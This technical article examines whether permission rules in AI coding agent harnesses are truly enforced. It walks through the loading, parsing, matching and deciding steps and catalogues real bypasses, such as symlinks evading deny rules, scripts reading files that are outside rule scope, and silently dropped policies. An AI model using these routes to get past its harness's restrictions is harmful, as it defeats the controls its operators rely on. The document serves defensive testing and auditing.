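# Verifying that declarative permission policies for AI agents are actually enforced

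## What a permission policy is and what it means for it to be enforced

A permission policy for an AI agent is a set of written rules that specify which actions the agent may take on a computer, which need a person's approval first, and which are forbidden. The agent consists of a language model and a program around it called the harness. The model only produces text. To read or change a file, or to run a command in the shell (the text interface to an operating system), it emits a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness then carries out the request or refuses it. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google are harnesses built mainly for programming, and each reads permission rules from files on disk.

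Each rule in a permission policy pairs a pattern that matches certain tool calls with a decision to allow, deny or ask. The harness runs an allowed call without asking anyone, refuses a denied call, and for "ask" pauses until a person decides. Some products use other terms. Codex rule files use "prompt" for ask and "forbidden" for deny, and Gemini CLI uses "ask_user" for ask. A policy also needs an order of precedence, because several rules can match the same call, and a default for calls that no rule matches.

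The harness enforces permission rules. Anthropic writes that they are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", whereas instructions in a prompt or a project's guidance file only shape what the model tries to do. If the model follows an instruction to stay out of a folder, it never tests the rule for that folder, so a session without incident is no evidence of whether the rule works. Some deny rules also change what the model sees: if a rule denies a whole tool, Claude Code and Gemini CLI both remove it from the tools shown to the model, so the model has no such tool to call.

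### An example policy

The following six rules, in a notation that belongs to no product, serve as the running example.

| Rule | Decision | Tool | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | deny | read | `secrets/**` |
| R2 | deny | edit | `deploy/**` |
| R3 | deny | shell | `git push *` |
| R4 | ask | shell | `git *` |
| R5 | allow | shell | `npm test *` |
| R6 | allow | read | `**` |

If no rule matches, the default is ask. Deny rules override ask rules, and ask rules override allow rules, regardless of the order of the lines. Paths are relative to the project's root folder. In a path, `*` matches within one folder level and `**` matches across all levels. In shell rules, `*` matches any text. A final `*` after a space also matches the command with nothing after it, so R5 matches a plain `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests.

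Reading `README.md` matches only R6 and is allowed. Reading `secrets/db.txt` matches both R1 and R6, and deny takes precedence. The command `git status`, which only reports a project's state, matches R4, so the decision is to ask. The command `git push origin main`, which sends local changes to a shared repository, matches both R3 and R4 and is denied. An edit to `src/app.js` matches no rule, so the default applies and a person has to approve it.

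### One tool call through the enforcement chain

Suppose the model requests `git push origin main`. Turning line R3 in a file into a blocked push takes six steps: load, parse, merge, match, decide, and apply. These steps form the enforcement chain. A fault at any step leaves the file unchanged.

The harness has to find the right policy files and read them at the right time. Codex scans its rule folders at startup, according to OpenAI's reference page *Rules*, so an edited rule takes effect only after a restart. It loads a project's own rules only if the user has marked the project's configuration as trusted. Claude Code reads a project's main settings file from the folder where the session is running and does not search the folders above it. On Linux and macOS, Gemini CLI loads an administrator's policies from the standard folder only if the root account owns the folder and no one else can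 write to it, according to Google's *Policy engine*. The same document warns that project-level policies currently have no effect in Gemini CLI.

Parsing turns text into rules. Each line must either become the rule its writer meant or produce an error that somebody sees. Claude Code prints a warning at startup when a deny or ask rule names a tool that does not exist, which catches typos. Codex lets the writer attach examples of commands that should and should not match a rule, and validates them whenever it loads the file. For R3, one example could be the push under discussion.

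Rules usually come from several sources: the user, the project, the organisation and the command line. The merge must keep every rule and give it the right precedence. In Claude Code, an organisation can turn on a setting that allows only its own managed rules, so R1 to R6 in a project file would have no effect. A rule's source can also change its meaning. A path pattern that begins with a single slash is relative to a folder determined by the settings file it appears in, so `/secrets/**` in a user's personal settings protects a folder inside the user's Claude configuration, not the project's `secrets` folder.

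Matching compares the call with each rule, and the three products do it differently. Claude Code compares the text of the command, after splitting compound commands into parts and removing certain wrappers, such as `timeout`, that only run another command. Codex compares a list of arguments with a prefix, so R3 would become the two words `git` and `push`. Gemini CLI writes the arguments out in a standard data format and tests them against a regular expression. Matching should recognise the same action however it is written, but none of the three fully does this. Anthropic says that a shell rule in Claude Code covers the form the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

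Codex splits a script into separate commands only when the script is simple. Otherwise it applies the rules to the whole script as a single shell invocation, which OpenAI describes as conservative. This is conservative for allow rules, because a complex script is not permitted just because one part of it is harmless. But it weakens forbidden rules, because a prefix written for a command inside the script no longer matches, and protection then depends on the other controls.

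Symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, raise the same problem for file paths. Claude Code applies a deny rule if either the requested path or the file it points to matches, and an allow rule only if both do. Translating a rule into another syntax can also widen it. In Claude Code's syntax, a deny rule for `secrets/**` covers a folder of that name at any depth under the current directory, while an allow rule with the same pattern covers only the one directly inside the current directory.

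After matching the call to R3 and R4, the harness has to decide what to do with it. Anthropic documents the order of checks for programs built on Claude Code's development kit: hooks (the user's own programs, which can block the call), deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode, allow rules, and finally a function in the surrounding program that answers in place of a prompt. R3 is a deny rule, so Claude Code refuses the call at the second step and never consults R4. However, an add-on known as a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses, if the machine has no managed settings and the session does not run on a Team or Enterprise login.

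Applying the decision means that the push does not run and the model receives a refusal. For an ask decision, the harness must wait for the person's answer and then run only the call they approved. As a precaution, Claude Code's file tools confirm when they open an approved file that its path still leads to the location the permission check approved.

### Three ways to settle a conflict between rules

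Claude Code checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A rule's specificity makes no difference, so a broad denial of all `aws` commands blocks a listing command even if a narrower rule allows it. Codex collects every matching rule and applies the strictest decision. With these three decisions, the two procedures always give the same result, because checking rules from strictest to least strict means the first match is also the strictest.

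Gemini CLI works with numbers. Each rule carries a priority from 0 to 999, and the matching rule with the highest number wins, whatever its decision. Rules also belong to tiers according to their source, and the final rank is

final priority = tier base + (priority ÷ 1000)

with a base of 1 for built-in rules, 2 for extensions, 3 for the project, 4 for the user and 5 for the administrator.

The table applies the example policy under each scheme. For Gemini CLI, it assumes that all six rules belong to the user and numbers them two ways, from 60 for R1 down to 10 for R6 and from 10 for R1 up to 60 for R6. Claude Code is in Manual mode, where it asks before most edits.

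| Tool call | Matches | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI, 60 down to 10 | Gemini CLI, 10 up to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| read `secrets/db.txt` | R1, R6 | deny | outside its rules | deny | allow |
| `git push origin main` | R3, R4 | deny | deny | deny | ask |
| `git status` | R4 | ask | ask | ask | ask |
| `npm test` | R5 | allow | allow, outside the sandbox | allow | allow |
| edit `src/app.js` | none | ask | outside its rules | ask | ask |
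| edit `secrets/db.txt` | none | deny | outside its rules | ask | ask |

If someone numbers the rules in a Gemini CLI policy upwards in file order, as is natural, the policy lets the agent read the secrets, even though every rule is present and valid and the engine works as documented.

Unlike Claude Code's rules, Codex's rules cover only shell commands. They determine which commands may run outside the sandbox, a restricted environment in which the operating system confines the agent's processes. R1, R2 and R6 have no counterpart among these rules; restrictions on files belong in the sandbox's settings. The example's default of ask does not carry over either, because under Codex's standard preset the agent reads and edits files in the working folder without asking, and a command that matches no rule can run inside the sandbox.

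The last row shows that identical precedence can still lead to different decisions. R1 covers only reading, so the example policy applies its default to an edit. In Claude Code, a rule against reading a path also stops the edit tool from changing it.

In Gemini CLI, a rule in a higher tier can override a denial in a lower one, whatever their priorities. If R1 is in the user tier with the highest priority, 999, and R6 is in the administrator tier with the lowest, 0, their ranks are 4.999 and 5.000, so Gemini CLI allows the read. Claude Code would refuse it, because a denial at any level overrides permission at any other level.

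Under strictest-wins, nobody can undo a denial by adding an allow rule, so a person checking R1 can ignore the allow rules. But a simple exception, such as permission to read one public file in `secrets`, needs some other mechanism. With priorities, the exception is easy to write, but the checker has to look at every rule that ranks above R1. The tiers have also changed. An earlier edition of Google's *Policy engine* had three, with the user at 2 and the administrator at 3, and the worked examples in the current edition still contain numbers that do not match its table.

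### Permission modes, and questions with nobody to answer them

A permission mode is a session-wide setting that changes how the harness treats tool calls, mainly those that no rule settles. Anthropic describes six modes for Claude Code. Manual mode prompts the user before most consequential actions. acceptEdits mode approves file changes in the working folder, and plan mode is for research and proposals before any editing. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. dontAsk mode denies any call that would otherwise prompt the user, and bypassPermissions mode removes nearly all prompts. Deny rules apply in all six modes. Explicit ask rules still prompt the user in bypassPermissions mode, but allow rules have no effect there because almost everything else is already approved.

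Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode by default. This changes the example policy's default even though the file stays the same. An edit to `src/app.js` goes through without a prompt, and an unlisted shell command such as `npm install` goes to the classifier. The classifier also considers limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", but it rereads them from the transcript each time and loses them if the harness condenses the conversation and drops the message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a firm guarantee.

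In Gemini CLI, a rule can list the modes it applies in, and a rule that lists none applies in every mode. The most permissive mode, yolo, uses a built-in rule that allows every tool. Because built-in rules are in the lowest priority tier, a user's deny rule should still override it.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two Codex settings as layers. The sandbox mode limits what a command can do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must ask for approval. The available approval values change between versions. Version 0.149.0 withdrew the value `untrusted`, according to release notes quoted in Crosley's *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, but a configuration copied from older instructions may still contain it.

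An ask decision needs a person to answer it, but agents often run unattended, for instance in automated jobs that test every change to a program. In unattended runs, Gemini CLI treats ask as deny. Claude Code does much the same from version 2.1.302. An unattended run with no mode set starts in Manual, and the harness denies calls that need approval unless a rule, a hook or the surrounding program approves them. Earlier versions could start some of these runs in auto mode, where the classifier would have decided whether to allow those calls.

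The outcome in Codex depends on configuration. An approval policy of `never` turns prompts off, a "granular" policy automatically rejects chosen kinds of prompt, and a reviewer agent can answer eligible requests instead of a person. OpenAI does not specify in that document what happens to a command whose rule requires a prompt when the policy is `never`, so R4 has to be settled by experiment. According to OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode*, unattended runs start in a read-only sandbox, and a launch option makes Codex skip the user's and the project's rule files for that run.

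When a harness turns ask into deny, a broken deny rule can produce the same result as a working one. Suppose R3 no longer has any effect. In an unattended Gemini CLI run, the push still matches R4, which asks for approval. Nobody answers, so the harness refuses the push, just as it would if R3 worked. The failure becomes visible only in an attended run, when the user is asked to approve a push that should have been refused.

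### The reference monitor and complete mediation

Computer security has had a standard for enforcement since the 1970s. Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different clearances to share one machine. The report assumed an attacker who already had a legitimate account, and proposed a reference monitor that checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do.

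Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that performs the check. It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can switch it off. The system must always invoke it; any program that runs without it becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same requirements. It must also be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured", because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

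The hardware of a Honeywell computer of the time confined each user's program to its own memory, but suspended that check during most of the operating system's work, including work on a user's behalf. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify. Anderson also had little faith in attack exercises as a substitute for analysis, because they can reveal flaws but a failed attack does not show that the system is secure.

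A harness's permission check is a reference monitor for tool calls, but it only partly meets the requirements for one. For example, Claude Code's check falls short of constant invocation because it applies file rules to its own file tools and to file commands it recognises in the shell, but not to a script that opens files itself. R5 permits `npm test`, and R1 does not restrict what the tests read because they are ordinary programs. Operating-system sandboxes are designed to restrict this kind of access.

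The policy needs protection against tampering because it is a file and the agent's work includes editing files. Codex keeps its configuration folder read-only inside the writable workspace. Claude Code protects its own folder, and no allow rule in a settings file can approve changes there in advance, although bypassPermissions lets them through. Modern harnesses seem furthest from meeting the smallness requirement. A decision in Claude Code can depend on hooks, mods, six modes and, in auto mode, the judgement of another language model, which no one can check case by case.

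*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gave Anderson's 1972 requirement of constant checking the name "complete mediation": "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder applied this to startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well. They were also wary of storing the result of a check, because the system must update it when the permission changes. The "don't ask again" option in a present-day harness stores a result in this way.

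Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, explains why dead rules survive. They advised designers to start from no access and grant permissions, because mechanisms that grant access fail differently from those that deny it. If R5 breaks, the developer gets a question at the next test run and looks into it. If R1 breaks, reads that should fail will succeed, but nobody notices because nobody attempts those reads in normal use.

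### Three claims inside the word "enforced"

A person who reports that a policy is enforced is making three claims, and each can be false while the others are true.

The claim about intent is that the rules express what their writer wanted. Saltzer and Schroeder predicted errors wherever people have to translate their protection needs into a very different specification language. R1's writer probably wanted to keep the agent from getting the contents of `secrets` by any route, but R1 covers only the read tool. Testing the harness won't reveal this gap, because the harness can follow R1 perfectly. Only someone who knows the rule's purpose can judge whether R1 expresses it.

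The claim about decisions is that, for each tool call, the engine returns the decision the declared policy requires. This covers every step from loading the policy to deciding, but the evidence often covers only some of them. Claude Code's permissions dialog lists the active rules and the file each one came from. This is evidence that the rules were loaded, parsed and merged correctly, but not that they are matched correctly to tool calls. Codex has a command that reports the strictest decision for a given shell command and set of rule files, without running the shell command. This tests matching and precedence, but only on the files the tester names, which may differ from those a live session has loaded.

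The claim about effect is that the policy's decision determines what happens. After a denial, for example, the agent does not read the file or change the repository through any route the policy is meant to cover. A refusal message in a transcript is weak evidence for this, since the agent may have received the same content through another tool. Anderson similarly distinguished proving that a model of a system is secure from demonstrating that the system as built corresponds to the model, and required both before a machine could be certified.

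## How declared restrictions stop working

Suppose an agent reads a file in `secrets` while R1, the deny rule from the example policy, is still in the settings file. The rule may have worked until an update broke it (a regression). It may never have matched a tool call in any version, because it was written in a form that the harness accepts but does not act on. Or it may work as documented but not cover the route the agent took. In all three cases, the user sees the rule in the settings file, the secret in the transcript, and no warning.

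The repair depends on why the restriction failed. If an update caused a regression, the vendor has to fix it, and until then returning to the earlier version restores the protection. If the rule never matched, the policy's owner has to rewrite it, and waiting for an update will not help. If the documented scope is too narrow, even a correctly written rule can be bypassed, so the owner needs another control, such as an operating-system sandbox.

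Repeating the tool call under an older version of the harness usually shows whether the failure is a regression. If the older version refuses the call, something changed between the two versions. If both versions allow it, the documentation should show whether the rule has the wrong form or is just too narrow to cover the call.

### Rules that never matched, and rules narrower than they look

One of Claude Code's file tools is called Write, so a developer who wants to keep the agent from writing to a `docs` folder might deny `Write(docs/**)`. Claude Code accepts this rule but never applies it to edits, because it checks all edits against rules for the Edit tool. Its search tools have the same problem. According to Anthropic, a deny rule for the Grep tool on `docs/**` does not stop Grep from searching `docs`; the developer has to write a Read rule instead. A developer might also create a `.claudeignore`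 file, modeled on other programs' ignore files, but it has no effect.

Some rules have no effect because they contain typos. Claude Code used to silently ignore any rule with stray text after its closing parenthesis. Since version 2.1.260, it reports such rules as invalid (Anthropic, 2026, changelog). Claude Code also warns at startup about unknown tool names, but it skips any name that contains an underscore. Tools from outside servers connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents extra tools, all have underscores in their names, so a misspelt rule denying one of them produces no warning.

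Documented limits on a rule's scope can surprise people as much as bugs do. A developer who turns on Claude Code's sandbox and also writes an ask rule for the whole shell tool might expect a prompt before every command. By default, sandboxed commands run without one, because Claude Code treats the sandbox as a substitute for that general prompt. Ask rules with a pattern, such as R4, still trigger a prompt. Similarly, a read rule also protects against editing, but it doesn't cover the separate tool for editing notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its results.

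Regressions are the hardest of the three to document. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) sometimes labels a fixed fault as a regression and names the version that introduced it, as with a broken paste function traced to version 2.1.105. The entries for the permission fixes described below lack this label, so they show which version repaired a rule but not whether the rule had ever worked.

### Loading

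Organisations deploy managed settings for Claude Code to their developers' machines. Before version 2.1.259, released on 2 September 2026, Claude Code still started if it could not parse these settings, but ran without them. *Claude Code v2.1.259 to v2.1.260 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) lists the affected sources: the managed settings file, the extra files that can accompany it, and the policy stores of macOS and Windows. One misplaced comma could therefore remove an organisation's restrictions from every machine that received the file. Claude Code now refuses to start and reports which source it could not parse.

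The refusal does not cover a missing file, which Claude Code still treats as the absence of a policy. The session also starts if the operating system denies Claude Code permission to read the managed file and no other administrator's source supplies a policy. That failure appears only in diagnostic output.

Adding one policy can also disable another. Anthropic describes several channels for delivering managed settings, including its own servers and a file on each machine. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked channel that delivers any policy setting and ignores nearly everything in the others. It doesn't warn about this, although its status command lists the sources it skipped. An administrator who adds a server-side policy can therefore disable a deny list in the file on each machine without changing that file.

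On Windows, Anthropic moved the managed settings file to a different folder and kept the old location as a fallback for a time. It removed the fallback in a release soon after 2.1.74 and marked the removal as a breaking change. Since a missing file causes no error, a machine with its policy only in the old folder would have kept running without that policy.

The cause of one loading failure is unknown. Claude Code version 2.1.163, released on 4 June 2026, fixed a fault that had "sometimes" kept the tool from applying an organisation's permission rules, according to *Claude Code v2.1.162 to v2.1.165 Major Updates* (2026), a summary by Classmethod, the Japanese cloud company where Ishikawa works. An intermittent fault like this makes it especially hard to collect evidence of enforcement, because a rule can pass a test in one session and be absent from the next.

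### Parsing and merging

Folder names often contain parentheses, as in `Finance (2024)`, and Claude Code's rule syntax uses parentheses to enclose the path. Before version 2.1.260, Claude Code treated file rules with parentheses in the path as invalid and discarded them. The shell sandbox ignored these rules too, and Ishikawa reports that folders that should have been read-only were writable as a result.

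Claude Code builds part of the sandbox's configuration from the permission rules. The sandbox and the permission check enforce paths independently, but here both took the path from the same rule, so both stopped enforcing it at the same time. The sandbox therefore did not serve as a second layer that holds when the permission check fails, which is how administrators often justify using one.

The same release fixed a parsing bug with the opposite symptom. If one file rule contained a pattern that Claude Code could not compile, such as one with an unclosed square bracket, every file edit in the session failed with an error message, which a developer would notice within minutes. Since version 2.1.260, a deny rule with an unusable pattern protects the literal path written in the rule, and an allow rule with such a pattern approves nothing.

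A parsing failure can also disable valid rules. Before version 2.1.101, released on 10 April 2026, a single unrecognised hook name made Claude Code ignore the entire settings file, including any deny rules. A team that shares one settings file could run into this without a typo, because older versions don't recognise hook names introduced in newer ones.

Managed settings had a smaller version of the same problem. Before version 2.1.283, one invalid value in the sandbox section caused Claude Code to drop nearly all the other sandbox settings. It now checks each field separately and sets most unreadable switches to their strictest value. Since version 2.1.282, when Claude Code cannot read a managed deny list or ask list, it also does not apply the allow rules written beside it. An organisation's mistake then causes extra questions and refusals, which people report.

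Rules that are parsed correctly can still lose their precedence when the harness combines them. Before Claude Code version 2.1.74, a user's allow rule could override an organisation's ask rule, contrary to the documented order. So could the list of permitted tools in a skill, which is a package of instructions the agent can load. If R4 had been an organisation's rule and a developer had allowed `git *`, Claude Code would have run `git status` without asking first, even though the organisation required it to ask. Both rules would have been valid and loaded, so reviewing the rule list would not have revealed the fault.

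### Matching

Most of the matching failures happen because the rule and the tool call refer to the same file, folder or program in different ways.

Symbolic links have caused this failure repeatedly. GitHub's *Claude Code permission deny bypass through symlink* (2025), an advisory published on 3 October, covers versions before 1.0.120. In those versions, a deny rule for a file did not apply when Claude Code reached the file through a link. Four months later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) described the same symptom in nearly the same words, and NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists 2.1.7 as the fixed version. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether the first fix had stopped working or had missed a route. In September 2026, version 2.1.268 fixed the reverse case, in which the rule's path went through a linked folder and the tool call used the folder's real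 location.

GitHub rated both advisories low in severity, the second at 2.3 out of 10. The rating is reasonable in general, since a suitable link must already exist. But it is a poor guide to the risk on a particular machine, where a linked folder may be part of the normal layout and the agent may use it during ordinary work.

Claude Code 2.1.163 fixed deny rules that had failed when a command wrote the home folder's path differently from the rule. Version 2.1.113, from April 2026, extended shell deny rules to commands started through more of the programs that only launch other programs. Until version 2.1.260, a rule that denied a skill by name missed skills in subfolders, because Claude Code lists those under a longer name. The deny check has also been weaker at times on commands too complex for the harness to analyse, which Anthropic addressed in version 2.1.90.

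A Gemini CLI user wrote a rule to deny git branch deletions, but found that the tool deleted branches anyway. On 1 March 2026, a contributor proposed a repair in *Fix(policy): fix commandPrefix matching by preserving spaces and hyphens in regex patterns* (Famous077, 2026), which attributed the failure to two components that treated text differently. One turned the rule into a regular expression and put a backslash before each space and hyphen. The other wrote out the tool call with plain spaces and hyphens, so the pattern supposedly never matched.

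This explanation is doubtful, because an escaped space or hyphen in an ordinary JavaScript regular expression still matches the plain character. A second change in the same request better explains the failure. Gemini CLI adds a condition to every command prefix that the next character has to end the word. The user's prefix already ended in a space, so the pattern required another delimiter after that space. The next character was the first letter of a branch name, so the rule did not match. If this is the cause, the same rule without the final space might have worked.

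Google's automated code reviewer nevertheless accepted the escaping explanation. The request also changed the project's existing tests, which compared the generated pattern with expected text and so could pass even if the pattern matched no real command. On 15 March a bot closed the request without merging it, because no maintainer had marked the problem as open to outside contributors. Google may have repaired the fault in some other way.

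### Deciding and applying

A rule can match a call correctly and still have no effect on whether the call is allowed. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages has a set of pre-approved domains. Until version 2.1.162, released on 3 June 2026, it did not apply users' permission rules to those domains. If a user had denied one of them, the rule was valid and matched the call, but the built-in approval still allowed it.

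Gemini CLI had a similar gap in yolo mode. Before version 0.39.1, it ignored the user's tool allowlist in that mode, so a list meant to limit the agent to a few tools did not restrict it. Whether such behaviour is a defect depends on what the vendor has promised. Claude Code's allow rules also have no effect in bypassPermissions mode, but Anthropic documents this as intended. Someone who moves a policy from one product to the other needs to check whether its allowlist applies in these modes, even if neither product has bugs.

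At the last step, the harness may make the right decision about one call and then run a different one. When Claude Code is about to ask for permission, a hook can answer for the user and change the call's arguments. Before version 2.1.110, released on 15 April 2026, Claude Code did not check the changed call against the deny rules. This violated Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, because the system relied on a check of the original arguments after they had changed.

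Two days after that release, version 2.1.113 fixed another fault at this step. Claude Code lets a shell call ask to run outside the sandbox, which is supposed to require a person's approval. Such calls had run outside the sandbox without a prompt. A log of the rules and their decisions could look normal in a case like this, because what is missing is the approval prompt.

### Two versions, two days, one read rule

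Claude Code's enforcement of read-deny rules became stricter and then looser again between 2 and 3 September 2026, while the rules themselves stayed the same. Version 2.1.259 applied the rules to more of the ways a shell command can name a file in its arguments, and to some compound commands that the earlier check had not followed. This was an improvement for the owner of a rule like R1, because the rule now blocked some reads that it had not blocked before.

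The trouble came from rules that some developers use to deny the agent access to build output, the files that a program generates from source code. Under a rule that denied reading anything in a folder called `build`, version 2.1.259 blocked the command `npm run build` in every permission mode. Here `build` is the name of a script, but the new check evidently treated it as a path. Some commands that changed folder and then searched for text also began to prompt the user, even in auto mode.

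Anthropic withdrew the extension the next day, in version 2.1.260, and gave these two effects as the reason. Ishikawa advised developers to upgrade if their builds had suddenly failed, which was good advice for them. But for anyone who relied on the wider denial, upgrading presumably reopened the routes that 2.1.259 had closed. The changelog lists the withdrawal under changes, among items such as new keyboard behaviour, so a reader who looks only at security fixes could miss it.

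The episode shows a problem that better programming alone will not solve. A shell command is a line of text, and only the program it starts determines which words name files. A harness that treats every possible path as a path blocks harmless commands, while one that detects only the forms it was programmed to recognise misses files. Reducing both kinds of error requires knowing how each program reads its arguments, and the agent can run thousands of programs, including ones it has just written. An operating-system sandbox does not need to interpret the command because it applies the restriction when a process tries to open the file.

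The excessive refusals lasted one day because they interrupted people at work. The gap that the extension was meant to close interrupted nobody, and no one has published how long it had existed. Saltzer and Schroeder described this asymmetry for mechanisms that deny access. It pushes vendors toward allowing more, because users complain at once when a build is refused, but usually nobody has a reason to complain when an action that should have been denied goes through.

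It also means that a test result may hold only for the version tested. Someone who tested one of the affected routes on 2 September, with 2.1.259 installed, would have seen a refusal and could have recorded the rule as enforced. The same test with the same policy would have failed on the previous version and, if the withdrawal was complete, on the next one.

### Rules whose meaning changes

A vendor can also deliberately narrow what a setting covers. The code then works as intended and the release notes describe the change, but a policy file that uses the setting restricts less than it did before.

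Organisations can use the `allowedMcpServers` setting to list the MCP servers that Claude Code may load. Until version 2.1.259, the list applied both to servers that users added and to those in the organisation's own server file. Since then it has applied only to servers that users add. If an organisation relied on the allowlist to block a server in its own file, Claude Code loads that server after the upgrade unless the administrator names it in a separate denylist. Ishikawa counts this among the four breaking changes in the two September releases.

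Anthropic documents other changes of this kind from the same autumn, and not all of them weaken the policy.

| Setting in Claude Code | Earlier effect | Later effect | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| `allowedMcpServers` | filters all MCP servers | filters only servers that users add | 2.1.259, 2 September 2026 |
| deny rule for the whole WebFetch tool | also blocks reading artifacts, the pages Claude publishes on claude.ai | no longer applies to artifacts, which need their own rule | 2.1.268, September 2026 |
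| web addresses in `deniedMcpServers` | do not block matching servers that Anthropic provides | block those servers too | 4 November 2026 |
| ask rules | also cover tool calls that a mod makes itself | cause no prompt for such calls; deny rules still apply | 9 November 2026 |

The vendor has a good argument for the change to WebFetch. Reading a page on claude.ai differs from fetching an arbitrary website, and a separate rule lets the user treat them differently. But the change also narrows existing rules by default. A user who wrote the denial in August to keep out all web content has to learn about the new rule to keep the same coverage. The vendor could instead have kept the old coverage until the user wrote a rule for artifacts, though this would have caused refusals that some users did not want.

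Changes like these make a regression hard to distinguish from a documented limit. When the upgrade is installed, the rule stops doing something it used to do. A year later, a new colleague who compares the rule's behavior with the current documentation will find no discrepancy and may conclude that whoever wrote the rule misunderstood the syntax.

### What counts of bugs can show

Individual cases show that each step of the chain can fail, but not how often, and the best available count of harness bugs was not designed to measure this. The count comes from *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026), which collected bug reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI from their public GitHub pages. It began with 6,051 reports that the projects had labelled as bugs and closed by 12 December 2025. Two of the researchers independently read these and removed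 duplicates, reports about obsolete versions, test entries, and reports caused by users' own mistakes or configuration errors. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. This left 3,864 bugs, of which 2,343 were for Claude Code, 1,192 for Codex and 329 for Gemini CLI.

Three of the researchers first read 200 reports per product and derived categories for the bugs from them. They sorted each bug by type, root cause, symptom and place in the system, then applied the scheme to the remaining reports, extending it where a report did not fit. Functional bugs made up 67.0% of the total. Errors in interfaces to other software, integration or configuration caused 37.3% of the bugs. The stage where the harness handles tool calls was affected by 37.6%, and the stage where it executes commands by 25%. A permission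 check has to run at these stages, so it is in the part of the program where users most often find faults.

Zhang and colleagues classed 66 bugs, or 1.7%, as security bugs: 37 in Claude Code, 22 in Codex and 7 in Gemini CLI. This percentage does not measure the share of permission failures, because none of the five bug types is specific to permissions. A deny rule with no effect could count as a security bug or a functional one, and security bugs include many things besides permissions. The 37.3% figure does not measure that share either, because it combines configuration with failed connections to other services.

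The selection of reports matters more than the labels. The researchers removed reports that came from configuration errors because they wanted to study defects in the products. That step would also remove a report from someone whose rule never matched because it had the wrong form, even though enforcement failed completely for the person relying on the rule. The sample includes only closed reports, so it also leaves out any fault that was still open in December 2025.

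Web browsers face a similar task and have a longer record. To defend against injected code, a website can send the browser a Content Security Policy that declares which scripts and other resources a page may load. The website's owner writes the policy, but the browser enforces it, and the browser is a large program that another organisation updates every few weeks. Franken, Van Goethem and colleagues observe in *A Bug's Life* (2023) that the policy "must account for virtually every newly introduced browser feature".

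The same pressure is visible in Claude Code, whose file rules were extended to cover existing ways of reaching a file. The rules began to cover shell input redirections in version 2.1.257, files written by one common shell utility in 2.1.269, and pasted image paths in 2.1.290.

Franken and colleagues studied publicly disclosed bugs in the enforcement of Content Security Policy. They used an automated system, BugHog, to run the demonstration code that accompanied the bugs in more than 100,000 revisions of Firefox and Chromium, the basis of Google Chrome, going back to the introduction of the policy mechanism. A change in the outcome between two neighbouring revisions shows where a bug was introduced or fixed. The researchers identified 123 distinct revisions of this kind for 75 bugs.

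If the demonstration fails in early revisions and succeeds in a later one, the browser once enforced the policy correctly and the bug is a regression. If it succeeds from the first revision that supported the feature, the protection was never there. Release notes for agent harnesses lack this information. The researchers also found that several bugs would have been fixed considerably sooner if browser makers had shared reports with each other, and that inconsistent handling led to the early public disclosure of three. Harness vendors could also benefit from sharing reports, since symbolic links and alternative spellings of a path cause problems for any program that matches rules against names.

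Franken and colleagues studied only browser bugs that had been found, disclosed and fixed, so the lifetimes they measured exclude bugs that are still undiscovered. Browsers have also had formal specifications and many outside researchers for years, while harness vendors can change the meaning of their own rules from one release to the next. These differences could make bug lifetimes longer or shorter in harnesses than in browsers.

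Bug reports alone cannot show how often declared restrictions fail. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of declared rules in use, the number of times agents attempted something those rules forbid, and the number of those attempts that succeeded. Vendors and researchers have published none of these figures. Bug reports also undercount failures, because people report a broken deny rule only after an agent has tried the forbidden action and someone has noticed that it succeeded.

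Recorded failures are also a poor basis for comparing products. Claude Code accounts for most of the incidents described here and 61% of the bugs in Zhang and colleagues' sample. But it also had 14,804 reports of all kinds on GitHub, against 7,988 for Gemini CLI and 3,883 for Codex, and Anthropic publishes detailed notes with nearly every release. A product with fewer recorded failures may have better enforcement, fewer users who test it, or less detailed release notes.

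## Choosing what to test and what result to expect

A tester can deliberately attempt a forbidden action on a harmless file or repository instead of waiting for an agent to try it. The tester then compares the outcome with what the policy's owner wanted. Each such test, called a probe, consists of a tool call, the decision the policy should return for it, and the effect that should or should not follow.

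### From a rule to its probes

The first step is to write down what the rule protects and which effect it is meant to prevent, without looking at its syntax. R1 is meant to keep the contents of the files in `secrets` from reaching the model, R2 to keep files in `deploy` from changing, and R3 to keep the agent's commits out of the shared repository.

The next step is to list every tool or other route that could produce the effect. For R1 in Claude Code, the tools include the read tool, search tools, which return matching lines, and shell commands, which can print files. File contents can also arrive without a tool call. A file that the user mentions in a prompt arrives as an attachment, a connected code editor shares the open file and the current selection, and Claude Code re-reads some files when they change on disk. Anthropic applies read-deny rules to the search tools, prompt mentions and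 editor context, but describes this as best-effort. Each route needs its own probe, because a rule enforced on one may not be enforced on another.

The list should also include routes the rule does not cover. A program the agent starts can open files itself, and a tool from an MCP server may be able to change the shared repository without using the shell. If the owner wants the restriction to apply to these routes too, the expected result is deny. The probe will fail, showing where the policy needs another control.

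Routes can differ between sessions of the same product. In Cowork sessions in Anthropic's desktop app, Claude runs shell commands through a different tool than usual. According to Anthropic, deny rules for the whole shell tool still apply there, but allow rules do not carry over. A team that uses Cowork should therefore test R3 and R5 there separately.

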